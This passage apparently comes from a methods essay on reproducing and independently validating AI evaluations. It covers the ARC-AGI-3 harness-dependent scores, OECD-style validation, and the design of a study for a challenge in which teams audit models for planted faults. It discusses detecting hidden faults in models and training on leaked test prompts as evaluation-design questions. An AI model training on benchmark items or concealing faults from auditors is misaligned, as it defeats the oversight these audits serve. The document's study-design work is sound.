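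These exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods. NIST's reported findings from the pilot cover method and process, not the model's results, so they don't provide a value for σ_L. Members also debugged the code together after the initial tests, which is a sensible way to develop a shared protocol but makes later agreement less informative about what a laboratory would get from the written instructions alone. To measure that, the members would have to run a finished protocol separately and compare results before discussing them.

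*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, gives some reasons why laboratories might get different results. Companies that host the same model may limit the length of its input or compress the model to save computing power, and either can change what the model can do. Even with a model's randomness setting at zero, its answers can vary because of how the provider groups requests. The network therefore asks evaluators to record the provider, model version, code and all settings.

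It also recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. Whether to use the same prompts depends on the purpose. Identical prompts suit a comparison under fixed conditions, but a prompt that works badly for one model shows little about what that model could do with a better one.

To catch faulty setups, the network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This will catch real errors, but evaluators who look for bugs only when they disagree with the developer will tend to end up agreeing with it. Results could then look more reproducible than they are. Evaluators could reduce this risk by checking the setup on a different task, or by also reporting their result from before the investigation.

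### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Results from protocols with the same name can differ by more than results from different laboratories usually do. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, ran both tests itself.

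The difference is the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information the model retains. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons, and the full results allow a fairer comparison:

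| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score was more than 35 points higher with the adapter at every setting. The model scored higher at the lowest effort with the adapter than at the highest effort without it.

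ISO 5725 assumes that laboratories follow the same method, so it doesn't describe this gap, which arose when one laboratory followed two methods. But if the instructions had been only "run the model on ARC-AGI-3", two careful laboratories could each have reported one of these scores and repeated it easily. A protocol has to specify the harness before anyone can measure the protocol's reproducibility.

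ARC Prize defends both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives models from different companies the same simple interface, so its score is better for judging whether Astra beats a rival. The adapter score shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it, which is more relevant to someone who plans to use Astra with those features.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had argued for its own settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI pointed out that its products don't work this way. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

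That is a good argument about real use, but OpenAI looked for a problem because the low scores had puzzled its researchers. A developer has less reason to investigate a harness that makes its model look too good. ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are therefore useful support, because they show that these memory features can make a large difference even when someone else runs the test. Those tests used a different model, however.

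People can easily misuse a score that is reported without the harness used to produce it. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, explains that GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. TNW had published the same comparison without this caveat. When both models used the Standard harness, the improvement was about 55 points instead of 92.

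The planted-fault challenge needs equally exact instructions. In the auditing game described earlier, the only team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. If the organisers don't specify what teams may inspect, a second laboratory could allow different access and get a very different score, even with the same 20 models and equally skilled auditors.

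## Designing an independent validation study

An independent study of the planted-fault challenge would test the organisers' main claim, that the protocol measures skill at finding faults nobody planted. People without a stake in the challenge would have to control the cases, the thresholds and the verdict, so the organisers couldn't run the study alone. Toxicologists have organised similar studies for decades to find out whether new laboratory tests can identify harmful chemicals.

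### How toxicologists validate a test

The main international guide for validation studies is the *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* of test methods, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2005. The OECD wrote it for biological tests but notes that its principles may apply to other tests. Some organisations, such as ECVAM in the European Union and ICCVAM in the United States, specialise in this kind of validation.

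The OECD defines validation as establishing a test's reliability and relevance for a specific purpose. Relevance, which is close to validity, is the extent to which the test correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest.

Before a full study, the OECD recommends a smaller phase called prevalidation, in which at least one laboratory other than the developer's tries the test. Experience has shown that tests that work well for their developers, or on a narrow range of chemicals, may do worse in a validation study. After prevalidation, the people in charge can start the full study, send the test back for more development or abandon it. If the existing evidence is strong, they can go straight to an independent assessment. A typical pilot of an AI protocol hasn't reached prevalidation, because only its authors have run it.

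In the full study, a sponsor appoints a manager or management team. Nobody overseeing the study should have a personal or financial conflict of interest in the test or the outcome, unless the sponsor has adequate safeguards of its own. The management team approves the chemicals and interprets the data. One experienced laboratory trains the others and helps them with problems. Three or four laboratories are often enough to show how much results vary between them. They normally test coded samples without knowing which chemical is which. The criteria for acceptable variability and agreement are set before the study starts. Finally, independent experts review the whole study.

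### Stating the claim and freezing the protocol

The OECD's first principle is that a test needs a stated rationale, including its scientific basis and regulatory purpose. For the planted-fault challenge, the claim might be that auditing teams using this protocol give the right verdict on more than 70% of models when the faults arose unintentionally. The use might be to help laboratories decide which models to inspect before release, and readers need to know that use to judge whether 70% is good enough.

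The organisers would then freeze the protocol, including the instructions, the time limit, teams' access to each model, the scoring rule and what happens if a team drops out. An outside group should be able to run it from the written version. Many benchmarks would fail this requirement. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) cites a review in which 17 of 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run scripts for reproducing their published results.

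A frozen protocol may still contain a mistake. *From Subjective Judgments to Auditable Standards* handles this sensibly. It locked its prompts and thresholds before collecting the corresponding outputs from language models that audit websites. When two checks later proved too lenient, it made only corrections that could add failures. Failed outputs also stayed in the denominator, so nobody could improve a score by rerunning a bad case. Neither of the two models tested met every requirement, and the paper withheld automated scores from both.

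The challenge could adopt the same rule. After the freeze, the organisers could tighten a requirement if they explained why, but they would have to start a new study to loosen one.

### Who does what

The organisers know the protocol better than anyone, and excluding them completely would probably produce a bad study. Outsiders might set up the software wrongly or misread the scoring rule, and the protocol would get the blame. A management group with no stake in the result could divide the work like this:

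| Task | Who controls it | What the organisers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and use | The organisers and the laboratories that would use the scores | Write the first draft |
| Protocol | The organisers, until the freeze | Train teams and explain the instructions |
| Models and answer key | A case panel | Describe the kinds of fault the protocol is meant for |
| Threshold | People who would rely on the scores | Object before the freeze if it seems unrealistic |
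| Scoring | Scorers recruited by the management group | Answer questions in writing, with every scorer seeing the reply |
| Analysis | An outside statistician | Check the calculations afterwards |
| Verdict | Reviewers who had no part in the study | Answer objections and publish any disagreement |

The people setting the threshold should start from the consequences of each kind of error, so the 70% used in this design is only an example. The management group should record everything the organisers tell the teams. Without that record, a hint such as "look closely at the medical questions" would be hard to tell apart from ordinary technical help.

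### Choosing and hiding the cases

The OECD advises involving regulators in choosing the chemicals, because regulators will eventually use the test. The selection should include enough harmful and harmless chemicals, with a range of strengths, and few or no chemicals whose hazard is obvious without a biological test, such as those that burn skin because they are extremely acidic. By the same reasoning, the challenge's case panel should leave out faults that a simple automated check would find.

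The panel's hardest job would be finding confirmed faults that nobody had planted. It could ask developers for old versions of models, saved before they repaired a confirmed fault. Some developers would refuse, since this would expose their mistakes. As a fallback, the panel could have several outside groups plant faults using methods the organisers don't know, but a good result would then support a narrower claim.

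Clean models would also be hard to identify. OECD notes that there may be no human data on chemicals that lack the effect of interest, which makes it impossible to calculate a test's false-positive rate. Developers likewise have little reason to document a model in which nothing went wrong. The panel would have to inspect candidates at length, and even then could say only that it had found no problems.

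In a chemical study, someone independent gives each sample a code and packages it so that the laboratory can't identify it. The panel could give each model a neutral name and put all of them behind the same interface. Auditors might still recognise a model, because it can reveal its developer when asked and they may remember its fault from the news. The panel should prefer unpublicised faults and ask teams afterwards which models they recognised. The statistician could then repeat the analysis without those cases.

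The staff who run the interface shouldn't know which models are faulty, since they might give it away. Scorers shouldn't know which team wrote an explanation. In the pilot, teams could get credit for describing the wrong fault. To prevent this, one scorer could write down which fault the explanation describes without seeing the answer key, and another could compare that description with the documented fault.

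### How many verdicts the study needs

The pilot had 20 verdicts, too few to show that the true rate of correct verdicts is above 70%. For independent verdicts, the usual approximate formula for the number needed is:

n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

p₀ is the rate the study has to rule out, and p₁ is the rate the researchers expect. z_α and z_β depend on the risks of error they accept, and are 1.645 and 0.842 for a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of success. If p₀ is 0.70 and p₁ is 0.80, n is about 119. To pass, the teams would need at least 92 correct verdicts out of 119, or about 77%, because a result only slightly above 70% could easily be due to chance.

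The number of verdicts needed depends heavily on how often the teams are expected to be right. If they were right 75% of the time, the study would need about 500 verdicts.

Verdicts from the same team aren't independent. With five per team and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the organisers must multiply 119 by 1 + 4 × 0.1, which gives about 167 verdicts. That means 34 teams and, since each team examines five models, 170 verdicts. If the correlation were 0.2, they would need 43 teams. Giving each team more models reduces the number of teams but increases the total work:

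| Models per team | Teams needed if the correlation is 0.1 | Total verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 119 |
| 5 | 34 | 170 |
| 10 | 23 | 230 |
| 20 | 18 | 360 |

However many models each team examined, the study would need at least 12 teams.

These figures also assume that no two teams examine the same model, so the main design needs 170 models, half of them with documented unplanned faults. The panel may not find that many. It could instead give each of 34 models to five teams, but some models are harder than others, so verdicts on the same model would also be correlated. If that correlation were 0.3, the 170 verdicts would be equivalent to only about 65 independent ones.

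A study with 170 different models would settle whether a verdict of "faulty" is reliable enough to justify an inspection, which the pilot left open. Suppose 5% of models in ordinary use are faulty and the teams' sensitivity is 0.8. After the pilot, the chance that a "faulty" verdict is right could have been between 7% and 63%. If the full study again found a specificity of 0.8, that range would narrow to about 13% to 28%. The laboratory from the earlier example inspects a model when the probability of a fault is above 10%, so it could then justify inspecting every model that a team calls faulty.

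A study of this size would show how well teams do on average but would rank them poorly. A within-team correlation of 0.1 means that teams differ only slightly in skill, so a score based on five models would have a reliability of about 0.36. Each team would have to examine about 21 models to raise this to 0.7. The organisers also say that a team's score measures its skill. To test this, they would need to compare each team's results on planted and unplanted faults, using far more than five models of each kind.

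### Disputes, failures and the conclusion

Some cases will be wrong despite the panel's efforts. For example, a team may find a real fault in a model the panel listed as clean. As the EnvOS tests described earlier showed, it is awkward when authors dispute cases after seeing the scores, even if many of their objections are good.

The challenge could let the organisers and teams object to cases after the last verdict is in but before anyone sees the scores. A referee who doesn't know how the teams answered would then rule on each objection. The final report should give the result with and without the disputed cases, along with the reasons.

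The management group should commit to publishing the results whatever happens. The OECD wants all the data supporting a judgment of validity to be available for expert review. For the challenge, this would include verdicts from teams that later withdrew, which might be the least flattering.

The reviewers should also limit their conclusion to the models, faults and access that the study covered. If all the faults came from chatbots, for example, a pass wouldn't support using the protocol on agents that write and run code. Moreira marks claims that readers could mistake for results with one of four labels: supported by published work, a design decision, a field observation or an untested hypothesis. The organisers could use such labels in their own paper to keep readers from mistaking a plan to cover agents for a finding.

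### What scientific challenges do

*TriALS* (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge in which 13 teams wrote programs to outline liver lesions in CT scans. Teams linked to the organisers could take part but couldn't win awards or appear on the public leaderboard. A separate data-management team made the test labels and kept them from all participants until the deadline. Each team could submit only one final entry per task, and the same automated system scored every entry.

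The answer key was also based on better evidence than the programs had. In one task, the programs received only scans made without contrast dye, on which lesions are hard to spot. The key used both these and scans of the same patients made with dye, so it included lesions that were invisible in the programs' input. The planted-fault challenge could do something similar by using faults that developers had confirmed with information the auditors don't get.

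These measures make it hard for a team to cheat, but they don't make the challenge's conclusions independent. The organisers still decided how to rank the entries, and the top teams took part in the analysis for the paper that reports their success. Elbatel and colleagues followed BIAS, a reporting guideline for challenges in biomedical image analysis. Good reporting lets readers see who made each choice, but the same people still make the choices.

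Elbatel and colleagues also tested whether the ranking was stable by drawing 1,000 new samples from the test results. On scans with contrast dye, the winner came first in every sample at all three hospitals. This makes it less likely that the winner came first by chance, but the samples contain only the original patients.

Testing on new patients can change a ranking considerably. *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (Zeghlache, Brahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge on monitoring an eye disease in which 12 teams reached the final. The main test used 34 patients from France, and an extra test used five from Algeria. The winner of the first task fell to fifth place on the Algerian data. Chance may explain much of the change because the Algerian group was so small. Even so, someone choosing a program for the Algerian clinic would have had little reason to rely on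 the French ranking.

### What AI guidance asks for

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a step-by-step guide to planning and reporting AI evaluations, including tests of new evaluation methods. Evaluators who follow it define their success criteria at the start and register the plan in a time-stamped repository. They then run any pilots, document the changes they make, and explain departures from the plan in the final report. These steps would expose a success threshold that evaluators changed after the results came in.

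But none of the listed steps requires anyone other than the protocol's developers to choose the cases or set the criteria. The organisers of the planted-fault challenge could follow the whole guide and still test their protocol on faults they planted themselves.

Carro and colleagues compare AI companies' incentive to report good results with the incentives that led drug developers to play down side effects. They note that in most jurisdictions regulators must approve a clinical trial's plan beforehand. PREP-Eval includes registration of the plan but not approval by a regulator. This is understandable, because the guide is meant partly for small teams and no regulator exists to approve every benchmark. Carro and colleagues do suggest that a company could make the guide part of its contract with an outside evaluator.

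NIST published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in 2026. Li and colleagues see it as a sign of growing institutional interest, and suggest that NIST could collect information on how people use benchmarks and share it with developers. This information would help a management group find the users who should set a threshold.

### Is independence worth the cost?

The full design needs 170 audits instead of 20, as well as scorers, reviewers and a case panel. Few research groups could pay for this, and for many protocols it would be a waste. The OECD accepts that the necessary level of assurance depends on the purpose. A benchmark used to find ideas for improving a model needs much less assurance than one used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

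The organisers can also plan to stop early if the results are poor. Suppose 12 teams go first, and the study ends if they get 42 or fewer of their 60 verdicts right. If the true rate is 70%, the study will end there about 55% of the time, saving almost two-thirds of the audits. If the true rate is 80%, there is about a 7% chance of stopping a study that might have succeeded. Stopping only for bad results doesn't make a false pass more likely.

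Expertise may be scarcer than money. There may not be 34 competent auditing teams, and the best ones may already work for the organisers or for companies whose models are in the study. The OECD warns that an inexperienced laboratory can affect the results, so recruiting weak teams to reach the target would be a mistake. It might be better to limit the claim to four named teams and give each 30 models. This would provide enough verdicts to judge those four teams, but little evidence about any others.

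Outsiders have interests too. The owner of a rival protocol may hope this one fails, while a paid evaluator may want the organisers' next contract. Laboratories that would use the scores may prefer a lenient threshold if a strict one would delay their releases. Complete neutrality is probably impossible, but the study doesn't require it. The management group can publish everyone's interests, pay evaluators the same whatever they find, and make sure no one with a stake controls both the cases and the threshold.

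The objection about time is harder to answer, because the models may be obsolete by the end of a long study and their successors may fail in new ways. One benchmark developer told Li and colleagues that a test prompt is valid only until he shares it, because companies will train on it. He estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes.

If each audit takes a week and all 34 teams work at once, the teams will finish in five weeks. Finding the models and recruiting the teams would take longer, but the panel could reuse much of that work.

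Toxicologists also have a shorter procedure, which OECD calls catch-up validation, for tests that resemble one already validated. The new test must share the essential features of the old one and match its accuracy on a minimum list of reference chemicals. Any extra chemicals must be ones the developers did not use to build the new test. The challenge could keep a similar reserve of secret cases for checking a revised protocol, and replace cases as they leak. A major change, such as giving teams access to a model's internals for the first time, would need a new independent review.

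Work on OECD's own guidance, Guidance Document 34, began in 1998 and took seven years. Valérie Zuang of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in slides on the website of the US National Toxicology Program (2023), described its principles as still valid but its process as no longer state of the art. An OECD workshop report likewise concluded that new technologies may need new ways of conducting validation. OECD is now revising the document, and ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods*, the outline of a conference session, says the revision will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready to validate. AI researchers would have to replace many of the procedures anyway, so it is encouraging that the principles still hold.

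### Cheaper steps

Authors who can't arrange a full study can still let other people control one part of it. The easiest option is blind re-scoring. The challenge's organisers could remove the teams' names from the 20 explanations and send them to two new scorers who have only the written rule. If the new scorers agreed with the original scorers much less than the original scorers agreed with each other, the written rule would be incomplete. Good agreement would support the rule, but it wouldn't show that the planted faults are realistic.

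Moreira's experiment on ways of criticising a software design checked whether its result depended on who decided that two critics had found the same defect, which is often a matter of opinion. The result held under four independent judgments of which defects were the same, including the one with the loosest standard for a match. This makes it unlikely that the result came from one arbitrary decision, although adding more judgments would not fix a test that was too easy to pass.

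Authors usually learn more from using another group's cases than from using its scorers. If another group supplied even ten models with faults it had devised itself, the organisers might discover that the teams had been recognising the organisers' method of creating faults. Ten cases would be too few for a precise estimate, but a fall from 80% correct to 50% would be a good reason to delay the full study.

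A third option is adversarial collaboration, in which the organisers design a test with someone who doubts their claim. Before collecting data, each side writes down what result it expects and what would change its mind. A sceptic might predict that teams will do no better than chance on faults planted by an unfamiliar method. The sceptic also has a stake in the result, but an opposing one, so the two sides are unlikely to agree on an easy test. They could still share a mistaken assumption, such as that every serious fault shows up in a model's answers.

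Even these steps take work that authors may have little reason to do. Of the five developers Li and colleagues interviewed, only one regularly updates his benchmark. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, mainly because of the cost and the lack of incentives. Developers often didn't know whether anyone used their work, and one who had meant to maintain his benchmark lost the incentive when he heard nothing about its use. Those working in industry said that their own safety evaluations didn't rely on published benchmarks.

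Five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts, can't represent the field. But if their experience is common, authors should look for a user before a validator. A laboratory that plans to spend money based on a team's score has a reason to pay for the study and can say which errors would hurt it most.
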